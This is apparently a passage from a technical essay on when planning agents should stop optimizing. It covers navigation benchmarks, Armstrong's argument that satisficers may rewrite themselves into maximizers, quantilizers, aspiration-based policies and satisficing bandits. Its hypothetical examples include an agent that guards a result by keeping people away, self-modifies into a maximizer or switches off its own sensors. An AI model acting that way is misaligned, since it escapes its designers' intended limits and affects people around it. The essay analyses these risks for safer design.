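Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) built a system of this kind in *CausalNav*. A learned world model predicts the results of short action sequences and advises a policy, but the system ignores the advice if the model's predictions have been too inaccurate. One of the two test tasks was Pendulum, in which the controller swings a rod upright and holds it there. The score is always negative, and closer to zero is better.

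In development runs, the fallback controller scored −1278 on the ordinary pendulum and −1235 on a longer, heavier one. When the researchers gave the planner's advice enough weight to matter, the scores dropped to −1332 and −1269. Ignoring the planner was therefore better by 54 and 34 points, or roughly 4 and 3 per cent. In all ten final runs, the system abstained from planning.

This is weak evidence for the check on prediction error. In the final runs, scores typically varied by more than 100 points from one training run to the next, which exceeds the losses from planning. The ten abstentions also didn't depend on the check, because the system switches planning off for any task with more than two possible actions, and this version of Pendulum has five. The system never trained a planning model for Pendulum in those ten runs, although Zhang and colleagues write that it recognized the bad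 model from prediction error alone.

On the other task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the check let the planner's advice through in seven of ten runs. But a further rule admits only advice that agrees with the action the policy already prefers. This rule is so strict that the planner could neither worsen nor improve the policy's choice, yet each decision still required 48 model predictions.

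### How close is worth the effort?

A planner that keeps minimizing latent distance after reaching the goal uses extra time, adds wear and risks undoing its work. In Singh's TwoRoom tests, one model typically succeeded after 21 of its 50 steps. Without the simulator's success signal, a robot would have issued another 29 commands. At 200 goals a day, that is 5,800 extra commands that could only correct small errors or introduce new ones.

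An agent that keeps moving after it arrives can also lose the goal. Liu and colleagues describe an episode in which the navigation model LightNav-0 came within 0.25 metres of a vase at step 40, turned away, and stopped 7.4 metres from it at step 280. LightNav-0 is a learned policy and doesn't minimize latent distance, but a planner with no arrival check faces the same risk. The researchers picked the episode as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such losses are.

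AlphaNav's replay is a rare case where we can see directly how much usefulness is lost by stopping sooner. The figures are averages over three trained models.

| Stop cutoff | Success | Decisions per episode | Mean final distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53.3% | 25.8 | 5.64 m |
| 0.8 | 52.9% | 22.9 | 5.56 m |
| 0.7 | 52.3% | 21.7 | 5.52 m |
| 0.5 | 50.8% | 20.1 | 5.53 m |
| 0.3 | 48.5% | 18.8 | 5.56 m |

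Lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.8 saves 11 per cent of the decisions and lowers the success rate by 0.4 percentage points. That is about 700 decisions saved for each success lost, which a user in a hurry might accept. A cutoff of 0.7 gives the smallest average distance, shown in the last column, but 0.9 gives the most arrivals within 3 metres. The differences are small, but they reflect the same conflict between pure minimization and the probability rule as the two plans for pushing a cube.

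Another plan is worth running if the expected improvement justifies the time it takes. Suppose a search takes 16 seconds, as it did for V-JEPA 2-AC, and the user is willing to wait 2 seconds for each centimetre of improvement. Another plan then has to bring the cube at least 8 centimetres closer to its target. If the cube is already within 4 centimetres, no plan can do that, so the robot should stop.

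That calculation assumes that every centimetre is worth the same, which is wrong for inserting a peg. A 10-millimetre-wide peg fits into an 11-millimetre hole only if its centre is within half a millimetre of the hole's centre. The Cube benchmark's 4-centimetre tolerance would be 80 times too loose, and stopping 4 millimetres away is no more useful than stopping 4 centimetres away. A robot inserting a peg should therefore keep going long after a cube-pushing robot would have stopped.

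Minimizing further or tightening the threshold won't help if the image doesn't show the error. If a camera frame of 224 by 224 pixels covers 60 centimetres of table, each pixel covers 2.7 millimetres, so an error of half a millimetre spans less than a fifth of a pixel. A sensible design would use a loose threshold to end the approach, then switch to a close-up camera or a touch sensor with its own tolerance.

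AlphaNav shows, at the scale of rooms, how a loose tolerance can hide imprecise stops. Of its stops, 55.6 per cent were within 3 metres of the goal, the benchmark's standard, but only 36.4 per cent were within 1.5 metres. About a third of the stops that met the standard would therefore fail a task that needs the robot to be within 1.5 metres. The agent had little reason to go closer, because its training labelled every position within 2 metres of the goal as a correct place to stop.

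A stricter definition of success can also change how systems compare. Liu and colleagues introduced a criterion that requires the object to be clearly visible. On a search task with six kinds of object, the Uni-NaVid system's score fell from 62.5 to 49.0 per cent under the new criterion, while their own system's score barely changed, from 83.0 to 83.6 per cent. They removed faulty episodes at the same time, so the stricter criterion may not explain the whole drop.

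### What a success rate hides

A success rate counts all arrivals within the tolerance equally, whether the robot took 20 steps or 500 and whether it ended 3 metres or 3 centimetres from the goal. If the trial ends at the first success, the rate also doesn't measure what the robot would have done afterwards.

Navigation researchers partly correct for time with "success weighted by path length", which multiplies each success by the ratio of the shortest path to the path the agent took. An agent that walks 20 metres to a goal 10 metres away gets half a point. Every failure gets zero, so the measure doesn't distinguish an agent that falsely reports success from one that runs out of time.

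Whether an agent's failures are false stops or timeouts can matter more than its success rate. The camera-only agent in the STOPWATCH diagnosis had 1,569 successes, 690 false stops and 741 timeouts. Suppose a success is worth 1, a timeout −0.5, and a false stop −3 because someone relies on the agent's report. The agent's 3,000 episodes then total about −870. An agent with the same 52 per cent success rate whose failures were all timeouts would total about +850.

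Refusals distort the success rate, and the direction depends on how the benchmark counts them. In the example with 100 goals, refusing the hard ones lowers the success rate over all goals from 66 to 63 per cent but raises it among attempted goals from 66 to 90 per cent. Refusing never improves a robot's score if refusals count as failures, however harmful the failures are, while a benchmark that ignores refusals rewards a robot for attempting only its easiest goal. If researchers report coverage alongside the failure rate among attempted goals, users can apply their own values of *B* and *C*.

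## Does a success threshold make an agent stop optimizing?

That depends on whether the threshold applies to the agent's distance from the goal or to its chance of success. An agent that maximizes its chance of ending within ε of the goal can still try to raise that chance after it appears to have arrived. If the agent instead accepts any plan with a high enough chance of success, it can stop optimizing once it finds one, but its rule doesn't specify which acceptable plan to run.

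### Thresholds on distance, probability and expected value

Suppose a robot pushes a cube towards a mark and succeeds if the cube is within 1 centimetre of it when measured later (the numbers are invented). Each push works 90 per cent of the time, and the robot's camera correctly tells a hit from a miss 90 per cent of the time. If the robot always stops after one push, its chance of success is 90 per cent. If it checks the camera and pushes once more after a reported miss, the chance rises to 97.2 per cent. Out of 1,000 attempts, the first push succeeds and the camera confirms it in 810. The camera reports a miss in another 180, and the second push succeeds in 162 of those.

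An agent that maximizes this probability gains by looking repeatedly. After one confirmation it is 98.8 per cent sure, but enough reported misses in a row would still justify another push. More looking therefore always raises the probability a little, as long as looking carries no penalty and the camera's errors are independent. The agent also gains by guarding the cube. If there is a 1 per cent chance each minute that somebody knocks the cube away, and the measurement comes in ten minutes, an unguarded cube has almost a 10 per cent chance of being moved. The agent could reduce that chance by holding the cube in place or keeping people away from the table.

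Such an agent stops only if further effort is penalized. If the penalty for each look is equivalent to losing 2 percentage points of success, the robot should look once after each push and stop at the first confirmation, because continuing could then add at most 1.2 points. The minimum-time reward that Vasan and colleagues tested similarly penalizes every step until arrival.

If the robot instead accepts any plan with at least a 90 per cent chance of success, it can stop after the first push, because looking and guarding wouldn't make the plan any more acceptable. But it would also accept a push that reaches 90 per cent by sweeping a glass off the table.

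A designer can also put the threshold on an expected value. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent whose threshold is an expected 9 paperclips, which it meets if, for example, it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. A reply to the post points out that this agent would also accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. If the designer caps every outcome at 9 before averaging, the same gamble has an expected value of almost zero.

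Distances are safer to average because they can't fall below zero, so one very good outcome can't make up for many bad ones. If the expected distance is at most 1 centimetre, the chance of ending more than 10 centimetres away is at most 10 per cent.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong argues that an agent with a threshold on expected utility may be as dangerous as one that maximizes. Let *U* be the utility in question. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected *U*, while a satisficer sometimes takes another, so

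expected *U* with a maximizer ≥ expected *U* with an otherwise equal satisficer

A satisficer that has found a complicated strategy for meeting its standard could instead turn itself into a maximizer and let its new self work out what to do. This may be easier if the agent can improve its own program.

The argument assumes that the agent can rewrite itself or build another agent, that doing so is easier than carrying out the original strategy, and that the resulting maximizer competently pursues the same *U*. Armstrong also sets aside cases in which others penalize an agent for being a maximizer. Even under these assumptions, the inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer, not that it is preferable to other acceptable options, so it seems too strong to say that the satisficer would "want" to become one.

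Several commenters on the post raised related objections. One asked why an agent that already meets its standard would change at all. The answer was that staying a satisficer might not meet the standard, while becoming a maximizer would. Another objected that an agent below its standard could decide as a maximizer would without rewriting anything.

A commenter called BruceyB constructed a case in which that isn't enough. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips. She enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or decline them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expectation before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer she would decline the 9, and her expectation would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally can meet her standard only by rewriting herself before the toss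 so that she will decline the 9.

The example works because Sally chooses one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she would plan to decline the 9 and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong concludes that such an agent would often behave like a maximizer anyway. Another participant replied that it would still differ from a maximizer when several strategies meet the standard, because it could choose among them by some other rule. With a standard of 8.5, for example, Sally could take either offer.

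Another reply builds the threshold into the utility function. If utility is 1 when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise, becoming a paperclip maximizer would lower the agent's utility. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function, and both sides agreed that their remaining disagreement was about terminology. The definition still matters to a designer, because a maximizer with bounded utility may keep checking that it has reached its goal and guarding the result, as the robot with the cube did.

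If the goal were repaired by requiring that the agent's expectation never fall below the threshold again, the agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, according to a reply in the same discussion, because its expectation can't fall without new information. The robot with the cube would switch off its camera after the first confirmation.

### A planner that can't rewrite itself

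LeWorldModel's planner doesn't meet Armstrong's premises. Its options are sequences of motor commands, none of which changes the search program or starts another one, so a search designed to stop at τ stops there. An agent that can write and run its own code meets the first premise, so Armstrong's argument applies more strongly to it.

The planner still optimizes until it stops, so a threshold doesn't protect it from plans that exploit errors in the world model. The search also determines which acceptable plan the robot runs. It starts with a bell curve over action sequences centered at zero, so stopping early probably returns a plan with smaller movements than a full search would. That preference may be sensible, but it is a side effect of where the search starts.

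Sally's difficulty can affect a planner with a fixed search too. Suppose a robot has to push a cube to a corner and then into a slot. If it accepts the first push that brings the cube within ε of the corner, it may leave the cube at an angle from which no later push gets it into the slot. The designer can avoid this by applying the standard to the whole task instead of to each push.

### Quantilizers

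Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for choosing among good options without always taking the best one. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people usually take, and ranks them by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top few per cent, in proportion to how common each action is.

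The table applies this to five ways of pushing a cube, using invented numbers and a threshold τ of 0.30. The last four columns give the probability that the agent runs each plan under each rule.

| Plan | Share of recorded human pushes | Predicted residual | Pure minimization | Top 10% | Top 30% | Any plan within τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.10 | 100% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| B | 4% | 0.20 | 0% | 40% | 13% | 20% |
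| C | 15% | 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| D | 30% | 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| E | 50% | 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the top 10 per cent of recorded pushes, the quantilizer takes all of A (1 per cent), all of B (4 per cent) and a third of C (5 per cent). Each share then grows tenfold, so it chooses A 10 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C 50 per cent. If plan A breaks a glass, a glass breaks in 1 per cent of people's pushes, in 10 per cent of this quantilizer's, and every time under pure minimization.

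A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction *q* makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If the designer overlooked some kind of harm, the expected amount of that harm therefore grows by at most a factor of 1/*q*, which is 10 for the top tenth and 100 for the top hundredth. According to *When to use quantilization*, no rule that keeps every action within this limit achieves a higher expected utility.

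A quantilizer does not use τ. In the example, one that samples from the top 30 per cent runs plan D a third of the time, although D ends outside the threshold. If the goal were so hard that all five plans ended outside the threshold, the quantilizer would still run one of them.

A designer who wants the agent to be able to refuse could have it sample only from the plans within τ, as in the last column, and refuse if there are none. The limit on harm then depends on the goal. In the example, 20 per cent of the recorded pushes pass, so no plan becomes more than five times as likely. With τ at 0.15, only plan A passes, and it becomes a hundred times as likely. If the agent also refused whenever fewer than 5 per cent of the trusted plans passed, no plan would become more than 20 times as likely.

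The first round of the cross-entropy method is close to quantilizing. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests approximating a quantilizer by sampling several actions and choosing randomly among the best. A planner would do this with the top tenth if it sampled 300 action sequences, kept the best 30 and ran one of them at random. But the cross-entropy method then samples new sequences around the best ones and selects again. If every round kept exactly the top tenth of the previous one, then after two rounds a sequence could be up to 100 times as likely as under the starting distribution. After thirty rounds the factor could reach 10³⁰, which gives no useful protection. The starting distribution isn't trusted either, because the bell curve around zero isn't based on behaviour that anyone has judged safe.

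Repeated decisions weaken the bound in a similar way. If a robot makes six plans in an episode and samples each from the top tenth, a particular series of six can become a million times as likely as under the trusted distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that much depends on the choice of trusted distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* applies quantilization to a policy for a whole sequence of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing that policy. The method is for problems with a finite number of states, whereas a continuous latent space has infinitely many.

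Quantilizers also partly address Armstrong's concern. Building a maximizer may be an excellent way to meet a standard, but a quantilizer will rarely do it if that action is very rare in the trusted distribution.

### Aiming at a range of expected outcomes

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) replaces the quantity to maximize with a target range, called the aspiration. The user specifies which expected totals are acceptable, for one measure or several at once. The algorithm works out which expected totals are attainable from each state and after each action, then chooses actions so that what remains of the aspiration stays attainable at every step.

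This leaves some freedom in choosing actions, which the designer can use to make the agent safer. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that resemble a default policy, make the result less variable, or avoid states from which the agent could cause great disorder. They advise against maximizing these criteria, because that could bring back the problems of maximization. Instead, they suggest choosing actions at random, with safer actions made more likely.

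With a single measure, the algorithm picks one action freely and, if necessary, mixes it with another to bring the average into the acceptable range. Suppose that range is 0.20 to 0.30 for the expected residual, and the robot freely chooses plan D from the table because it is the gentlest. D's residual of 0.40 is too high, so the algorithm could run D two thirds of the time and plan A one third, for an average of 0.30. That average is acceptable, but two thirds of the runs end outside a τ of 0.30.

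The designer can avoid this by using probabilities of events as the measures. For example, an aspiration could require at least a 90 per cent chance of ending within τ and at most a 1 per cent chance of breaking something. This is the acceptance rule with a second condition and an explicit way to choose among the plans that pass.

An upper limit on the probability of success would also remove the reward for endless checking, but it can require the algorithm to fail on purpose. Suppose the allowed range is 90 to 95 per cent, and the algorithm can choose between a plan that works 99 per cent of the time and one that always fails. It would have to run the failing plan about 4 per cent of the time to stay within the range. For most tasks, it seems better to set only a lower limit and use a penalty on effort to end the checking.

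If no policy can meet the aspiration, the algorithm can detect this before the first action, because the aspiration doesn't overlap with the attainable totals. The designer still has to decide whether the agent should refuse or aim for something else. A latent planner can't do this calculation as it stands, because the algorithm assumes a finite environment with known transition probabilities and no recurring states. The algorithm also has to optimize internally. With one measure, it computes a maximizing and a minimizing policy to find the ends of the attainable range, although it need not follow either.

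### Standards that can be met

Bandit problems provide exact results about agents that look for something good enough. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward whose average the agent doesn't know. In a satisficing bandit, the agent looks for an arm whose average reward exceeds a standard *S*.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyze an agent that always chooses the arm with the largest value of

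*n* × (average reward so far − *S*)

where *n* is the number of times it has tried the arm. In their example, the agent has tried arm 1 seven times with an average of 0.4 and arm 2 twice with an average of 0.6. If *S* is 0.7, the values are −2.1 and −0.2, so it chooses arm 2, which it knows less about. If *S* is 0.3, the values are 0.7 and 0.6, so it stays with the familiar arm 1, although arm 2 has done better. With the same data, a standard that is out of reach so far makes the agent explore, and one that it has already met makes it settle.

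They prove that if at least one arm's true average exceeds *S* and none equals it, the agent will, with probability 1, eventually choose only arms whose average exceeds *S*. On average, each try changes an arm's value by its true average minus *S*. The value of an arm whose average is below *S* therefore keeps falling until the agent switches, while the value of an arm whose average is above *S* tends to rise. The agent is guaranteed to settle on the best arm only if *S* lies between the best and second-best averages, and a designer seldom knows where that is.

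The required certainty also matters. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), an arm must meet a standard with a set level of confidence. If that level is below 100 per cent, the total loss from unsatisfactory choices can stay below a fixed limit however long the agent runs, but at 100 per cent the loss keeps growing with the logarithm of time. The robot with the cube had a similar problem, because no finite number of looks could make it completely sure.

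### Standards that no option meets

If *S* is higher than every arm's average, all the values in Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's formula drift downwards, and the agent keeps switching to the arm with the least negative value. In the long run this keeps the values roughly level, so the agent tries each arm in proportion to 1/(*S* − average). The further *S* is above the averages, the closer the agent comes to choosing at random. If two arms pay 0.9 and 0.5 on average, the worse arm keeps getting one try in six when *S* = 1, and about 49 in 100 when *S* = 10.

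Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, simulated a satisficing agent on an eight-armed bandit problem over 1,000 runs. When the success threshold was set to the highest possible reward, the agent's regret (its total loss compared with always choosing the best arm) grew linearly. Lowering the threshold as evidence came in reduced the regret, though the proof for fixed thresholds doesn't cover a changing one.

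*Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) gives a related method for neural networks. In each state, the standard is a weighted average of the overall target and the value of the best known action. The weight on the target is the current shortfall divided by the target. In a navigation task, the agent explored widely at first and narrowed its search at an average return of about 0.8, while a comparison method with a similar return did not.

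In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, and the highest possible return is 200. Tsuboya and colleagues set the target at 195. If the target were an impossible 400, the shortfall in the same formula would never drop below half the target, so even an agent that balanced the pole perfectly would keep exploring.

The SELECT algorithm, from *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024), limits the damage in another way. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, then picks at random one of the arms that algorithm chose. It tries this arm a set number of times, then keeps using it as long as a cautious estimate of its average reward stays above the threshold. Otherwise, it starts another round.

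If some arm beats the standard, the expected total shortfall below the standard stays under a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. The limit is higher when the best arm beats the standard by less. If no arm beats it, SELECT never detects this and keeps starting new rounds, but its regret has the same kind of bound as the ordinary algorithm's, so the average loss per try still shrinks.

In the earlier example of a mark beyond a raised edge, a planner that minimizes distance can't improve further once the cube is against the edge. A robot that must get the cube within 1 centimetre of the mark, and tries a different kind of push after every miss, would keep going until its budget ran out. So without a rule for refusing or giving up, the threshold leads to more activity than minimization does. It may also do more harm than the bandit results suggest, because a failed push can send the cube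 off the table, whereas a failed try in a bandit problem leaves the other options unchanged.
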